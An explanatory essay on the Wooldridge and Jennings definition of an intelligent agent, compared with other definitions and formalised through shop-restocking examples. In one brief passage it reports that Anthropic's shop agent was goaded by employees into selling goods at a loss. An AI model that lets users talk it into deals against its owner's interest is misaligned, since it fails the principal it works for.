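# The Wooldridge and Jennings definition of an intelligent agent and its use for AI agents in markets

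## What "agent" meant in computing and economics before 1995

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it to meet objectives. Researchers have applied the word to thermostats, office robots, trading programs and, most recently, large language models that use software tools. Two definitions from 1995 still shape much of the discussion. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) described an agent by four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. In *An Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems*, Hayes-Roth (1995) described an intelligent agent as a system that perceives, reasons and acts. Lawyers and economists had by then long used "agent" in their own senses, and all of these meanings apply to software that buys and sells for a firm.

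For example, Andon Labs, a company that puts AI systems in charge of small businesses, runs a shop in San Francisco through an agent named Luna. Vending Times reports that Luna received a budget, a corporate card and a set of digital tools, and had to choose products, set prices and find vendors, while people did the physical work. Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic had earlier set up a shop agent with much the same job in Anthropic's office. In the June 2025 blog post *Project Vend*, Willison quotes that agent's instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0".

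Both are language-model agents. A large language model is a program that continues text, and by itself it produces an answer and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a description of its situation and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, from which the model generates its next request. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the office shopkeeper had a web search tool for researching products and an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking people to restock the shelves. To restock cola, an agent in such a loop might read that the supply is low, search for a supplier, email an order, read the reply, and change the price.

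Like the shop agent, a ten-line script that orders thirty cans of cola whenever the count drops below ten spends its owner's money without anyone's intervention. Both are programs, so calling either one an "agent" is informative only if the word means more than "program". What else a program needs to qualify depends on which sense of "agent" is meant.

### Acting, acting for someone, and choosing

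Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions that software researchers were using at the time. They traced these to two everyday uses of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They took the first as the basic notion because anyone who acts for another also acts. A bacterium, for example, acts, but not on anyone's behalf. IBM's definition, which they quote, is closer to the second use and describes software that carries out operations "on behalf of a user or another program".

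In law, an agent is someone whom another person or firm, the principal, has authorised to act on their behalf, and a contract that the agent makes within that authority binds the principal. Economists borrowed both terms to describe a problem of incentives. A shop owner who hires a manager cannot watch everything the manager does, or learn everything the manager knows about suppliers and customers. If their interests differ, a flat wage gives the manager little reason to haggle with a wholesaler. A share of the profit gives the manager more reason, but it also makes the manager's income depend on things outside the manager's control, such as the weather. The principal-agent problem is to find the arrangement of pay and supervision that costs the principal least.

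Anthropic's shop shows that software fits the economic model of principal and agent awkwardly. The agent lost money, and Anthropic reports that employees goaded it into selling them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. This resembles the textbook case in that a principal paid for its agent's bad bargains. But the textbook explanation assumes a manager who gains something by shirking or favouring friends, and it is far from obvious that the software gained anything from its discounts.

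Economists also have a broader use of the word, in which an agent is simply a decision-maker with preferences, information and a set of available actions. A household, a firm or a central bank can be an economic agent, and none of them needs a principal. (In the shop, owner and manager are both economic agents, though only the manager is an agent in the lawyer's sense.) Economists usually express the preferences as utility, a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better for the decision-maker. Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard model has the agent choose the action $a$ from its set $A$ that makes expected utility largest:

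$$\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{s} p(s)\, u(a, s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent assigns to circumstance $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in that circumstance. Suppose a shopkeeper must order either 20 or 40 bottles of lemonade at $1 each, sells them at $3, and throws away any left over. Customers want 40 bottles on a hot day and 20 on a cool one. The small order earns $40 on either day, and the large order earns $80 on a hot day and $20 on a cool one. If the chance of a hot day is 40 per cent, the large order earns $44 on average, so a shopkeeper who cares only about average profit will place it. For a more cautious shopkeeper, whose utility is the square root of profit, the expected utility is 6.26 from the large order and 6.32 from the small one, so this shopkeeper orders 20 bottles.

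The model leaves out how the shopkeeper learns the forecast, places the order or does the sum. The computing sense of "agent" depends on those details.

### Contact with an environment

Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines the vocabulary. An agent's environment is whatever it senses and acts on, such as a room for a thermostat or a file system for a maintenance program. A percept is one item of input from the environment, and an action is anything the agent can do to change it. For the shop agent, an email from a wholesaler is a percept and a price change is an action. An agent only ever has partial control over its environment. The wholesaler may not answer, and actions have preconditions. Wooldridge's example is buying a Ferrari, which fails if the agent doesn't have the money.

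Wooldridge contrasts agents with expert systems, programs that solve problems or give advice in one specialist field. The classic example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980), in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, print one of them: if the culture came from blood, the organism is causing significant disease, it entered through the gut and the patient's defences are weak, then treatment should cover the bacterium bacteroides. MYCIN worked backwards from the goal of prescribing a therapy, selecting the relevant rules and checking their conditions. When no rule could supply a missing fact, it prompted the doctor for it. In evaluations on blood infections and meningitis, it performed nearly as well as a subspecialist.

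MYCIN did plenty of reasoning but had no contact with the patient. Doctors typed in every fact it used and received every recommendation it made. Wooldridge calls such systems "inherently disembodied". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history by the system's makers, recounts that the team first imagined a monitor that would draw on the hospital's pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology computers and warn of bad prescriptions. They built a consultant that took typed answers instead, partly because it let them put off linking the three computers. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that the team also meant to try MYCIN on the wards but never did, and that they retired its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978.

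The Ventilator Manager (VM), a successor to MYCIN, shows that expert systems differ from agents more in how they are connected to their surroundings than in how they reason. VM used the same general kind of rules as MYCIN to follow patients on breathing machines in intensive care. As Fagan and colleagues describe it, VM took measurements directly from the monitoring equipment and ran through its rules whenever a new set arrived, every two to ten minutes. It could therefore report that a patient had been breathing too fast for half an hour, which MYCIN could not do because it worked from a snapshot. VM had its own percepts, but it could only print suggestions for the staff and had no direct means of treating patients.

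The contrast has a weak point, because Wooldridge and Jennings allow the environment to be "a user via a graphical user interface". On that reading, the doctor at the terminal is MYCIN's environment, the typed answers are percepts, and a question on the screen is an action. MYCIN fails to be an agent only if its environment is the patient. The same choice of environment determines whether software that only advises a shopper counts as an agent in the shopper's market.

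### Symbols against reflexes

Once a program has sensors and a way to act, its designer must decide how it chooses actions based on what it senses. Researchers disagreed sharply about this through the 1980s and early 1990s.

The older school built on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that a physical system manipulating symbols according to symbolically coded instructions is capable of general intelligent action. An agent of this kind keeps a symbolic model of the world and decides what to do by something like logical deduction. The planning program STRIPS, from 1971, took a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions with preconditions and effects, and searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. Wooldridge and Jennings report that it proved ineffective on problems of even moderate complexity. In 1987 David Chapman published theoretical results indicating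 that more refined planners would also be unusable when time was short.

The main problem was time. An agent has to turn its sensor data into accurate symbols and reason with them while the answer is still useful. Wooldridge points out that when an agent proves a certain action is best, the proof concerns the world as it was when the deduction began. If the world has changed since then, the action may be a poor one, and with full first-order logic there is no guarantee that the deduction will end. If a shop agent takes an hour to compute the best price, for example, that price may already be out of date. Execution raised a related problem. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, pointed out that a robot that follows its plan without checking that each step has worked is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings.

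Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dropped the central model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. They were made of parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action. In this design, called the subsumption architecture, every layer maps situations to actions, and more basic layers such as obstacle avoidance override the rest.

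A simulation by Luc Steels shows how far such rules can go. Vehicles on a distant planet must collect rock samples, without a map and without radio contact with one another. Each vehicle follows a short list of rules, in order of priority:

1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples at the mothership, drop them.
3. If carrying samples elsewhere, head towards the mothership's signal.
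4. If there is a sample here, pick it up.
5. Otherwise, move at random.

Because the rocks lie in clusters, Steels had the vehicles leave trails, as ants do. A vehicle returning with samples drops radioactive crumbs. An empty vehicle that meets the trail follows it outwards and picks up some of the crumbs, so trails to exhausted sites fade. Wooldridge reports near-optimal performance in many situations, even though the vehicles do not plan or store the locations of the rocks.

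The reactive school had working robots, a considerable advantage over a tradition whose planners mostly ran in simulated worlds. But its successes were in moving around and fetching things. Wooldridge lists three problems with the approach: an agent that acts only on local information takes a short-term view, it is hard to see how such an agent could learn from experience, and designers had only trial and error for getting a desired behaviour out of many interacting layers. Restocking a shop before a holiday, for example, requires information from beyond the present moment.

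By the time Wooldridge and Jennings wrote their survey, many researchers wanted hybrid agents, with a fast reactive layer beneath a slower planning layer. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling had instead specified an agent in logic and compiled the specification into a simple circuit, so that all the symbolic work took place before the agent ran.

### Perceiving, reasoning and acting

Barbara Hayes-Roth, of Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, defined intelligent agents at the start of *Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (1993), the technical report behind her 1995 journal article. She wrote that they continuously perform three functions: perceiving changing conditions in the environment, acting to affect those conditions, and reasoning to interpret perceptions, solve problems, draw inferences and determine actions. Ordinarily perception informs reasoning and reasoning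 guides action, but "in some cases perception may drive action directly".

Her test case was Guardian, an experimental program that, like VM, monitored intensive-care patients. In one episode with a simulated patient, Guardian is tracking heart rate and blood pressure when the pressure falls. The low reading triggers a new control plan to respond quickly and lowers the priority of routine monitoring, so the perception system filters the incoming data more heavily. Guardian then runs the faster of two available methods of diagnosis, finds that the patient is getting too little fluid, and increases the fluid intake. When the pressure returns to normal, the emergency plan ends and monitoring resumes at its old rate. Unlike MYCIN and VM, Guardian itself acts on what it perceives, though only in simulation.

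The episode also shows that, on this account, the perception system condenses, ranks and filters data according to what the reasoning needs at the time. In an early experiment, this cut the data to under a tenth of what the sensors delivered without making Guardian perform worse. But the overall evidence for the design was thin, because in 1993 the working version of Guardian followed about twenty continuously measured variables and Hayes-Roth had applied it to a few simple scenarios.

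If the definition allows reflexes, it is unclear what counts as "reasoning". Franklin and Graesser remarked that the definition has room for reflex actions if one interprets reasoning broadly. On the broadest interpretation, any fixed link from percept to action "determines" an action, so a thermostat reasons. Hayes-Roth gives this some support by saying that the definition covers agents with extremely limited and stereotyped behaviour. Yet when she compares her design with Brooks's, she objects that his has not been extended to support reasoning, which makes sense only if reasoning is more than a layer of reflexes.

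Her architecture suggests a reading between the two. It contains reflex arcs, which connect perception directly to action, bypass the reasoning component, and run at least ten times faster. Guardian also has what she calls a reflex mode for patients whose condition is volatile, in which only a broad class of responses is chosen in advance and the particular response depends on events. Reasoning still determines when to use reflexes and which class of them to arm, but not each action. So a system can satisfy the definition even if many of its actions are unreasoned, provided that some part of it interprets the situation and can change what the reflexes do.

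Hayes-Roth also used the economist's word "utility" to judge an agent's overall behaviour. Guardian could give urgent problems priority over everything else, or it could respond to every problem immediately and do less general monitoring. She wrote that either policy might yield the higher utility, depending on the value model. Utility in an economic model represents the decision-maker's own preferences, whereas here it is a standard that someone has to supply for grading the program.

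Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence did not require an agent to reason. The definition that Franklin and Graesser quote from it covers whatever people can regard as sensing its surroundings and changing them through effectors, the parts that carry out actions. This is much broader than a definition that requires reasoning, broad enough for critics to ask whether a payroll program would qualify. Such cases did not trouble Russell and Norvig, because they offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

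The cola script is an agent by their definition because it takes in a stock count and sends out an order. It is an agent by Hayes-Roth's definition only if applying a single if-then rule counts as reasoning. The language-model shopkeeper fits both definitions much better, since it reads a supplier's offer, weighs it against a budget and can decide to stop stocking the product. Neither definition includes a principal, so neither distinguishes an agent that spends its owner's money from one that spends its own.

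## The four properties set out in 1995

In the early 1990s "agent" was a fashionable word in the software business. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a British newspaper's prediction that agent-based computing would probably be the next big advance in software, and a consultancy's forecast that the industry would be worth about $3.5 billion by 2000. Jennings, in *Agent Software*, found people using the label both for small features, such as the tip wizard that advised users of Microsoft's Excel, and for industrial systems with thousands of lines of code. Researchers had no agreed definition either. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for them as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of artificial intelligence.

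Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that if people are building useful systems, it hardly matters whether they agree on terminology. But they feared that without any discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, a word that conveys nothing because people apply it to anything.

In 1994, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining an agent by its actions, as something that acts without outside guidance and does as well as it can on some measure. They rejected this definition because it would count a transistor as an agent and because actions are hard to pin down. In 1914, for example, Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed an archduke and started a world war, and each of these seems a valid description of the same event. They also considered reserving the word for "high-level" systems that reason explicitly with symbols, but that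 would have excluded Brooks's robots. The 1995 definition instead lists four properties and leaves open how a system comes to have them.

### Autonomy

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) describe an autonomous agent as one that operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state. They credit this to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) argued that autonomy is a relation, so a system is always autonomous from something. A system is autonomous from stimuli if its behaviour depends on its own beliefs and goals as well as the latest input. Its autonomy from other agents can be executive, meaning it chooses how to carry out a task, or motivational, meaning it has goals of its own. A program finding a traveller the cheapest flight has executive autonomy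 if it chooses where to look, but its goal comes from the traveller.

Castelfranchi also described a "double filter" that protects an agent from influence. The agent takes on someone else's goal only if doing so serves its own interests, and it accepts a belief only if the belief is relevant and credible. Promises and threats can change what such an agent does but not what it believes. For example, a wholesaler could pay a shop agent to stock a new drink, but not to believe that the drink will sell. By this standard, Anthropic's shopkeeper had weak control over its goals, because it gave discounts that lost money.

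The email monitor xbiff is a simple program that acts without intervention. It ran in the background on Unix computers, checked for new mail and changed an icon when some arrived. Wooldridge's example of a system that lacks autonomy comes from object-oriented programming. An object, in a language such as Java, is a bundle of data together with the procedures, called methods, that work on them. Other parts of the program can reach an object's private data only through its methods, so the object has some control over its state but none over its behaviour. For example, if a shop's software has a stock object with a public method for ordering cans, any other object can call that method with the number 400, and the order goes out whether or not the shop can sell that many.

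Jennings and Wooldridge write in *Applications of Intelligent Agents* that agents request actions from one another, and that the agent receiving a request decides whether to carry it out. Wooldridge repeats a slogan for this: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money."

*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) uses an imaginary car plant to show how an agent might refuse a request. A welding robot has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred, who handles regular orders. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks it to commit to welding four of hers, and it declines because that would conflict with its promise. Alfred won't release it from the promise. Brenda then appeals to the program that coordinates the plant, which orders the robot to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. The robot can therefore turn down a colleague but is still subject to the coordinating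 program's orders. A shop owner would presumably want software that can likewise turn down a supplier but stops when the owner tells it to.

The difference between objects and agents is less sharp in code than the slogan suggests. Wooldridge accepts that a programmer can write a method that decides whether to comply with a request, and claims only that the standard object model doesn't include such decisions. There is little need for them when one team designs all the objects, because the team can make the objects serve a common goal. Agents from different organisations may have no common goal, and an action that one agent requests may be against the other's interests. The ability to refuse therefore matters most when software from different firms interacts.

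### Social ability

Wooldridge and Jennings defined social ability in 1995 as interacting with other agents, and possibly with people, "via some kind of agent-communication language". They took this from Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel, who had described agents the year before as programs that exchange messages with their peers in such a language, and who allowed that an agent might be as simple as a subroutine. A message in an agent-communication language typically has a label for the kind of act it performs, such as informing, requesting, offering or declining, along with its content. The receiving program can use the label to determine whether "Forty cans at $20" is an offer or a report of yesterday's sale.

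Shoham gives the example of a program that acts as an airline's booking clerk. It tells a passenger which flights are available, books a seat, refuses to book the same passenger on a conflicting flight, asks a supervisor for permission to make an exception, and reports back that the supervisor has said no. Steels's rock-collecting vehicles affect one another through their trails of crumbs, but they cannot ask one another for anything.

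Jennings adds that, besides a channel for messages, an agent needs some internal mechanism for deciding when to make requests and for judging those it receives. In 1999 Wooldridge went further and denied that exchanging streams of bits, as millions of computers do every day, is really social ability. People reach few of their important goals without help from others, who have goals of their own. To get that help, they have to negotiate, think about what the others want, and do things they wouldn't otherwise choose to do, such as paying for the help.

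On this stricter reading, a shop's card terminal has no social ability, even though it contacts a bank at every sale. A purchasing program would have it if it asked a wholesaler for a discount, learned that the wholesaler wanted to clear old stock, and offered to take all of it for ten per cent off. Wooldridge considered this ability much less well understood than the exchange of data. He left it to other chapters of the same textbook and limited his own to agents acting alone. His account of how agents decide, which is the more detailed part of his chapter, therefore doesn't cover dealing with other agents, as every trader must.

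### Reactivity and pro-activeness

Wooldridge and Jennings do not attribute reactivity or pro-activeness to anyone in particular, although Kaelbling had argued in 1987 that any intelligent system in an unpredictable environment must respond to changes in that environment.

A reactive agent perceives its environment and responds "in a timely fashion to changes that occur in it". What counts as timely depends on the environment. The Ventilator Manager's cycle of several minutes suited intensive care but would be far too slow for trading shares by the second. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, isn't reactive because it takes an input, computes an output and stops. Jennings and Wooldridge call such systems functional and contrast them with operating systems and network managers, which interact with their surroundings over long periods and are much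 harder to design correctly.

A pro-active agent can "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative" as well as respond to events. In one of the imaginary cases that open the 1995 survey, a personal assistant program detects that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking into travel before the user asks. Jennings gives a more modest example, an agent that monitors internet discussion groups and passes on whatever is likely to interest its user. A program that finds a flight only when asked has a goal but doesn't take the initiative.

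Jennings still counts such programs as agents, in a category he calls "service performing". He also has a category of "gopher" agents for simple tasks, such as reminding a lecturer of a class every Monday at two o'clock. But he presents all four properties as necessary conditions. These positions are consistent only if "taking the initiative" is read loosely enough to include a scheduled reminder.

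Wooldridge points out that having a goal is easy, because every procedure has one. Its programmer assumes certain conditions at the start and intends a certain result at the end. For example, a procedure that buys 40 bottles of lemonade for a street fair might compare suppliers, pick the cheapest, place the order and book a delivery. This works as long as the fair goes ahead and the offers don't change while the procedure is running. If the cheapest supplier sells out halfway through, the procedure may crash, and if the organisers cancel the fair, it will still go on buying lemonade.

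An agent should notice both events and change course, but a program that restarts its comparison whenever any supplier changes a price may never place an order. Wooldridge compares these failures to two kinds of manager, one who continues a project long after it has lost its point and one who keeps switching projects and finishes none. He writes that it isn't hard to build a system that only pursues goals or one that only reacts, but he considered balancing the two effectively still essentially an open problem in 1999.

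### Optional attributes, and why a market cannot assume benevolence

Researchers associated other attributes with agents too, and Wooldridge and Jennings list four without requiring any of them:

- Mobility is the ability to move around an electronic network.
- Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information.
- Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so that each will always try to do what is asked of it.
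- Rationality is, "crudely", the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and doesn't act to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs allow.

Rationality in this sense requires much less than the economist's model does. An agent needs only some goals and some beliefs about how to reach them, with no numerical probabilities or utilities. The shopkeeper who orders 20 bottles of lemonade and the one who orders 40 are both rational in this sense, because either order is a way to make a profit.

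Benevolence is the wrong assumption for agents in a market. Suppose a wholesaler would accept $15 for a case of cola and a shop would pay up to $25. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but each extra dollar for the wholesaler is a dollar less for the shop. A benevolent wholesaler would never refuse a request, so it would sell at whatever price the shop asked for and would be hard to tell from a software object.

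Wooldridge and Jennings cite Rosenschein and Genesereth for this assumption, though the pair's own work was about agents that don't share goals. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1984) sets out a formal framework in which agents with "disparate goals" can communicate, make promises and strike deals. They found that such agents coordinate and cooperate more easily than agents that can't communicate. Agents with conflicting goals can therefore cooperate, but each needs a reason to accept the deal.

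Veracity is also unsafe to assume, because a seller that overstates its costs may get a better price. An agent can bargain without lying, for instance by not revealing the most it would pay, but it can't count on the other side to be honest.

### Mental descriptions and the light switch

Wooldridge and Jennings call the four properties on their own a "weak" notion of agency, which they regard as relatively uncontentious. One can picture such an agent as a Unix process with the four properties. The "strong" notion adds that people think about the system, or build it, using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers also used the concept of emotion, and others gave their programs cartoon faces.

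Shoham used mental concepts to build agents. In his programming language, AGENT-0, an agent's state consists of mental components such as beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and agents send one another messages such as requests. He defined an agent as anything whose state people *view* as made up of such components, and he accepted that this puts agenthood "in the mind of the programmer".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. People constantly take this stance towards each other, as when they say that Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain. They can also take it towards any other system, including a machine. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that a description of an agent needs at least one attitude about how the world is,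 such as belief, and at least one that guides action, such as desire or intention. The economist's model includes both kinds of attitude, representing beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities.

Almost anything can be described this way, however. Shoham gives the example of a light switch. We can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so whenever it believes we want it to. Flicking the switch is how we tell it what we want. This description fits everything a working switch does, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description that predicts just as much.

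McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had already distinguished between whether such a description is legitimate and whether it is useful. Saying that a machine believes something is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Saying that the light switch believes something may be legitimate, but it is not useful.

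McCarthy thought mental descriptions are useful even to people who have the program's code. Someone with the complete listing usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment. Simulating it may be a billion times too slow, and perhaps no finite number of simulations would support a general statement about what it does. The beliefs ascribed to the program may also be closer than its code to what the designer had in mind, which helps with finding faults. In his example, a user complains that a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, won't run a program. The system may believe that the user doesn't want to run the program, that it has just run, or that the user's quota has run out. A maintainer can often test these guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside.

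The same test has different results for different market software. Asking what the ten-line cola script believes does not help its owner, because the rule is shorter than any account of its beliefs. But if a language-model shopkeeper has ordered far too much cola, its owner may well make progress by asking whether it had an old stock count or a mistaken idea of demand.

Calling a component a "belief" can give the false impression that the label explains something. Shoham asks for three things before anyone uses such a word: a precise theory of belief, a demonstration that the component obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory is useful for analysing or designing the machine. If the labels were arbitrary, he remarks, one could equally swap "belief" with "commitment", or call the components F112 and F358.

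Later in the 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. A program could have all four properties and still fail this second definition because it is simple enough to describe mechanically. Whether a system meets the definition may also depend on the observer. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that the more people know about a system, the less they need to explain it by its beliefs. Competing shops might therefore regard a pricing program as an agent, while the engineer who wrote it regards it as a formula.

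### The 1999 restatement

In his 1999 chapter, Wooldridge reorganised the list. He defined an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. An *intelligent* agent is one whose autonomous action is also "flexible", meaning reactive, pro-active and social. The thermostat and xbiff are therefore agents, though not intelligent ones, whereas the 1995 wording required all four properties for a system to count as an agent.

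This distinction avoids arguments about whether a simple control system counts as an agent. But usage remained inconsistent. Jennings and Wooldridge make the same distinction, then immediately say they will use "agent" as short for "intelligent agent". In their view, combining all four attributes in one program gives agents their power and distinguishes them from objects, expert systems and other kinds of software.

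The restatement also ties an agent's behaviour to its "design objectives", where the 1995 list mentioned only goal-directed behaviour. These objectives are fairly clear when a firm writes a program for its own use, but less clear for a shopkeeper built on a general-purpose language model. One company trains the model to be helpful to whoever is writing to it, and another may instruct it to make a profit. When a customer asks for a discount, those objectives conflict, and the definition doesn't specify which is the agent's.

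### Comparison with perceiving, reasoning and acting

Hayes-Roth's definition requires a system to perceive its environment, reason, and act. The 1995 properties cover perception and action, since a reactive agent has to sense changes and respond to them, but they don't include reasoning. A system could have all four without reasoning explicitly, which fits with Wooldridge and Jennings's decision the year before not to exclude Brooks's robots. The omission matters to someone who wants to understand an agent's choices, because such a system may have no chain of reasoning to inspect.

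Hayes-Roth's definition, in turn, leaves out autonomy. A purchasing program might read stock levels and suppliers' offers, work out the best order, and send it once the owner clicks "approve". It perceives, reasons and acts, so it is an intelligent agent by her definition. But it can't place an order without direct human intervention, so in that respect it isn't autonomous. Removing the approval step may be the most important change the owner ever makes to the program, even though it doesn't change how the program perceives or reasons.

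The definitions are closer on timing and initiative. Hayes-Roth judges agents in demanding settings partly by their timeliness. If an intensive-care patient has several problems at once, the agent must treat the critical ones well enough and soon enough to save the patient's life, even if the treatment isn't ideal. Her broad account of reasoning allows initiative but does not require it.

Social ability is the largest difference. Franklin and Graesser noted that Wooldridge and Jennings add a requirement to communicate on top of autonomy, sensing and acting. In Hayes-Roth's definition, other agents can appear only as part of the environment. She mentions reporting to and consulting with the rest of the medical team, but as a task in intensive-care monitoring, not as part of her definition. Leaving communication out of the definition is reasonable when the whole team wants the patient to recover.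 But a trader faces other parties with their own goals, who can refuse an offer and may be trying to predict what the trader will do next.

Whether one important kind of market agent has social ability may depend on how the property is worded. Suppose two shops have programs that read each other's posted prices every hour and adjust their own. The programs exchange no messages, so they lack social ability in the 1995 sense, which requires a communication language. Wooldridge's 1999 wording requires only that agents can interact with others to satisfy their design objectives. That might cover two programs that influence each other through prices alone, although he goes on to describe negotiation and cooperation.

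## A formal model of perceiving, deciding and acting, 1991 to 1999

Wooldridge's 1999 chapter also contains a small mathematical model of an agent in its environment. The model makes precise what an agent gains by seeing more or remembering more, but it leaves out the time an agent spends deciding what to do. In experiments in 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff had already studied what an agent loses by taking that time.

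### States, actions and histories

The model begins with a set $S$ of states the environment can be in and a set $A$ of actions the agent can take. Suppose a restocking agent must buy a case of cola within two days, and each day the price is equally likely to be 8 or 12 dollars, whatever it was the day before. Three states are enough to describe this market: *cheap* (no cola yet, price 8), *dear* (no cola yet, price 12) and *stocked*. The agent has two actions, *buy* and *wait*.

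The environment is a function that takes the present state and the agent's action and gives the set of states that could come next:

$$env : S \times A \to \wp(S)$$

Here $\wp(S)$ is the collection of all sets of states. In the cola market, waiting when the price is dear gives the set {cheap, dear}, because tomorrow's price could be either, while buying gives {stocked}. If every such set has a single member, the environment is deterministic and its behaviour is predictable. The function gives the possible next states but not their probabilities, so anyone who wants to calculate an average price has to add them.

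In its most general form the agent is a function too. It takes the whole sequence of states so far and gives an action:

$$action : S^* \to A$$

Wooldridge calls this a standard agent. Together, the agent and the environment produce a history, in which states and actions alternate:

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_2 \xrightarrow{a_2} \cdots$$

A history is possible if each action is the one the agent's function gives for the states up to that point, and $env$ allows each new state. In one possible history, a restocking agent finds the price high, waits, finds it high again, buys, and is then stocked.

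An invariant is a property that holds in every possible history of an agent in an environment. Wooldridge's example is a controller for a nuclear reactor, where the desired invariant is that the reactor doesn't blow up. The shop owner wants the invariant that the cola is in stock after at most two actions. A thousand successful trial runs don't establish an invariant, because the agent may fail in another possible history.

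Two agents are behaviourally equivalent in an environment if they have the same histories there, even if they work differently inside. For example, an agent that buys at any price and an agent that buys at any price up to 15 dollars are equivalent in the cola market. They would behave differently in a market where the price sometimes reached 20 dollars. Wooldridge therefore calls two agents equivalent without qualification only if they have the same histories in every environment.

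### What the agent can see and remember

An agent doesn't receive the state of its environment directly. It receives percepts, so Wooldridge adds a function for perception, and the agent now chooses its action from the sequence of percepts:

$$see : S \to P \qquad\qquad action : P^* \to A$$

If $see$ gives the same percept for two different states, the agent cannot distinguish them. In Wooldridge's example, a thermostat has one percept for "too cold" and one for "temperature OK", so it cannot distinguish a cold room when John Major is Prime Minister from a cold room when he isn't. An agent with a different percept for every state has perfect perception, and an agent with only one percept perceives nothing useful.

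Suppose first that the restocking agent can see whether there is cola on the shelf but not what the wholesaler charges. It then cannot tell *cheap* from *dear*. The agent pays 10 dollars on average, and it gains nothing by waiting because tomorrow's price also averages 10 dollars.

Now suppose that it sees the price and can remember having waited. It buys on the first day if the price is 8. Otherwise it waits, and on the second day it buys at whatever the price is. Its average payment is

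$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 \right) = 9$$

and it always buys in time.

To represent memory, Wooldridge gives the agent a set $I$ of internal states. A function called $next$ combines the current internal state with the latest percept to give a new internal state, and the agent chooses its action from that:

$$next : I \times P \to I \qquad\qquad action : I \to A$$

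The agent perceives, updates its internal state, acts, and starts again. For the restocking agent, four internal states are enough:

| Internal state | Percept | New internal state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | cheap | order | buy |
| start | dear | hold | wait |
| hold | cheap or dear | order | buy |
| order or done | stocked | done | wait |

It may seem that an agent with internal states can do more than one without them, but Wooldridge points out that it is no more powerful than a standard agent. The reason is that its internal state depends only on where it started and what it has perceived since. If the agent starts in $i_0$ and receives the percepts $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$, its action is

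$$action(next(\dots next(next(i_0, p_0), p_1) \dots, p_n))$$

Since $i_0$ is fixed, this is a function from sequences of percepts to actions, which is what a standard agent is. A standard agent can also be converted into an agent with internal states, by making the state a complete list of the percepts so far. The advantage of internal states is that they can be smaller than this list, which grows for as long as the agent runs. The restocking agent, for example, only has to remember that it has waited once.

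A purely reactive agent has no memory of any kind. Its action depends on the present state alone:

$$action : S \to A$$

Every purely reactive agent has an equivalent standard agent that ignores everything except the latest state. The reverse is not true, as the cola market shows. The agent with a memory waits if the price is 12 dollars on the first day but buys at that price on the second. A purely reactive agent must respond to that price in the same way on both days. If it buys at 12 as well as at 8, it pays 10 dollars on average, just like the agent that can't see the price. If it buys only at 8, it misses the deadline whenever the price is 12 on both days, which happens with probability 1/4.

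This weakness depends on what the present state includes. If the wholesaler's page also displayed "last day to order", *dear on the last day* would be a separate state, and a purely reactive agent could follow the 9-dollar policy. An agent can also add such information to the environment, as Steels's rock-collecting vehicles do by leaving trails of crumbs.

### Pursuing a goal while the world changes

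In this model an action follows a percept immediately, because a mathematical function takes no time. A real agent takes time to decide, and its environment may change while it does.

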